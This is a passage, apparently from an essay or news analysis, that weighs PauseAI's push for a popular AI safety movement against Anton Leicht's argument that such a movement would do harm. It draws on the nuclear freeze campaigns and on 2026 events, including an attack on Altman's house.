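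PauseAI argues that AI safety most lacks political support. It says a politician whom an expert has convinced that advanced AI is dangerous will still do nothing, because acting would annoy a rich industry and no voter has asked for it. PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament told it in February 2026 that she agreed with its position but needed more public support. It therefore wants to build a constituency that politicians can see and count, with volunteers who train other volunteers. It thinks a crisis may briefly make a treaty possible, and that a movement must already exist to use that chance.

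The argument about voters is similar to the thinking of the lobbyists against the MX missile, who highly valued a dozen farmers with a signed letter. But PauseAI is tiny compared with the nuclear freeze movement. It spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, and its largest protest, in London, drew about 300 people, while the freeze march of 1982 drew up to a million.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would do harm. He says the policies needed for AI safety change too quickly for a movement to keep up. A movement that demanded a halt at GPT-4's abilities, or a fixed limit on computing, would already have an unworkable demand, and supporters tend to treat a change of demand as betrayal. They would also have trouble telling whether they were winning, because people can't see the risk of extinction fall as they can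 see road deaths fall.

Leicht expects more popular causes, including jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies, to take over such a movement. He also fears that it would discredit existing support. He argues that when the Senate refused to block state AI laws in 2025, senators believed the opposition to the block was genuine. If wealthy donors had visibly organized that opposition, the industry could have dismissed it as artificial. Any excess by protesters would also damage the experts negotiating quietly. He prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse.

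Some later events support him. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum, and PauseAI had to condemn the attack publicly. A director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other complaints about AI.

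Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organized groups take part will shape the law. He has a point. A popular movement against data centers now exists whether or not AI safety advocates want one, and if they don't join it, they will have no say when its leaders negotiate over electricity bills.

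The anti-nuclear campaigns also weaken Leicht's claim that movements can't change their demands. The freeze campaigners took up a nuclear test ban, and the MX coalition settled for a limit on the missile. These changes took years. The campaigners could take that long because each year brought another funding bill, but PauseAI believes it has much less time.
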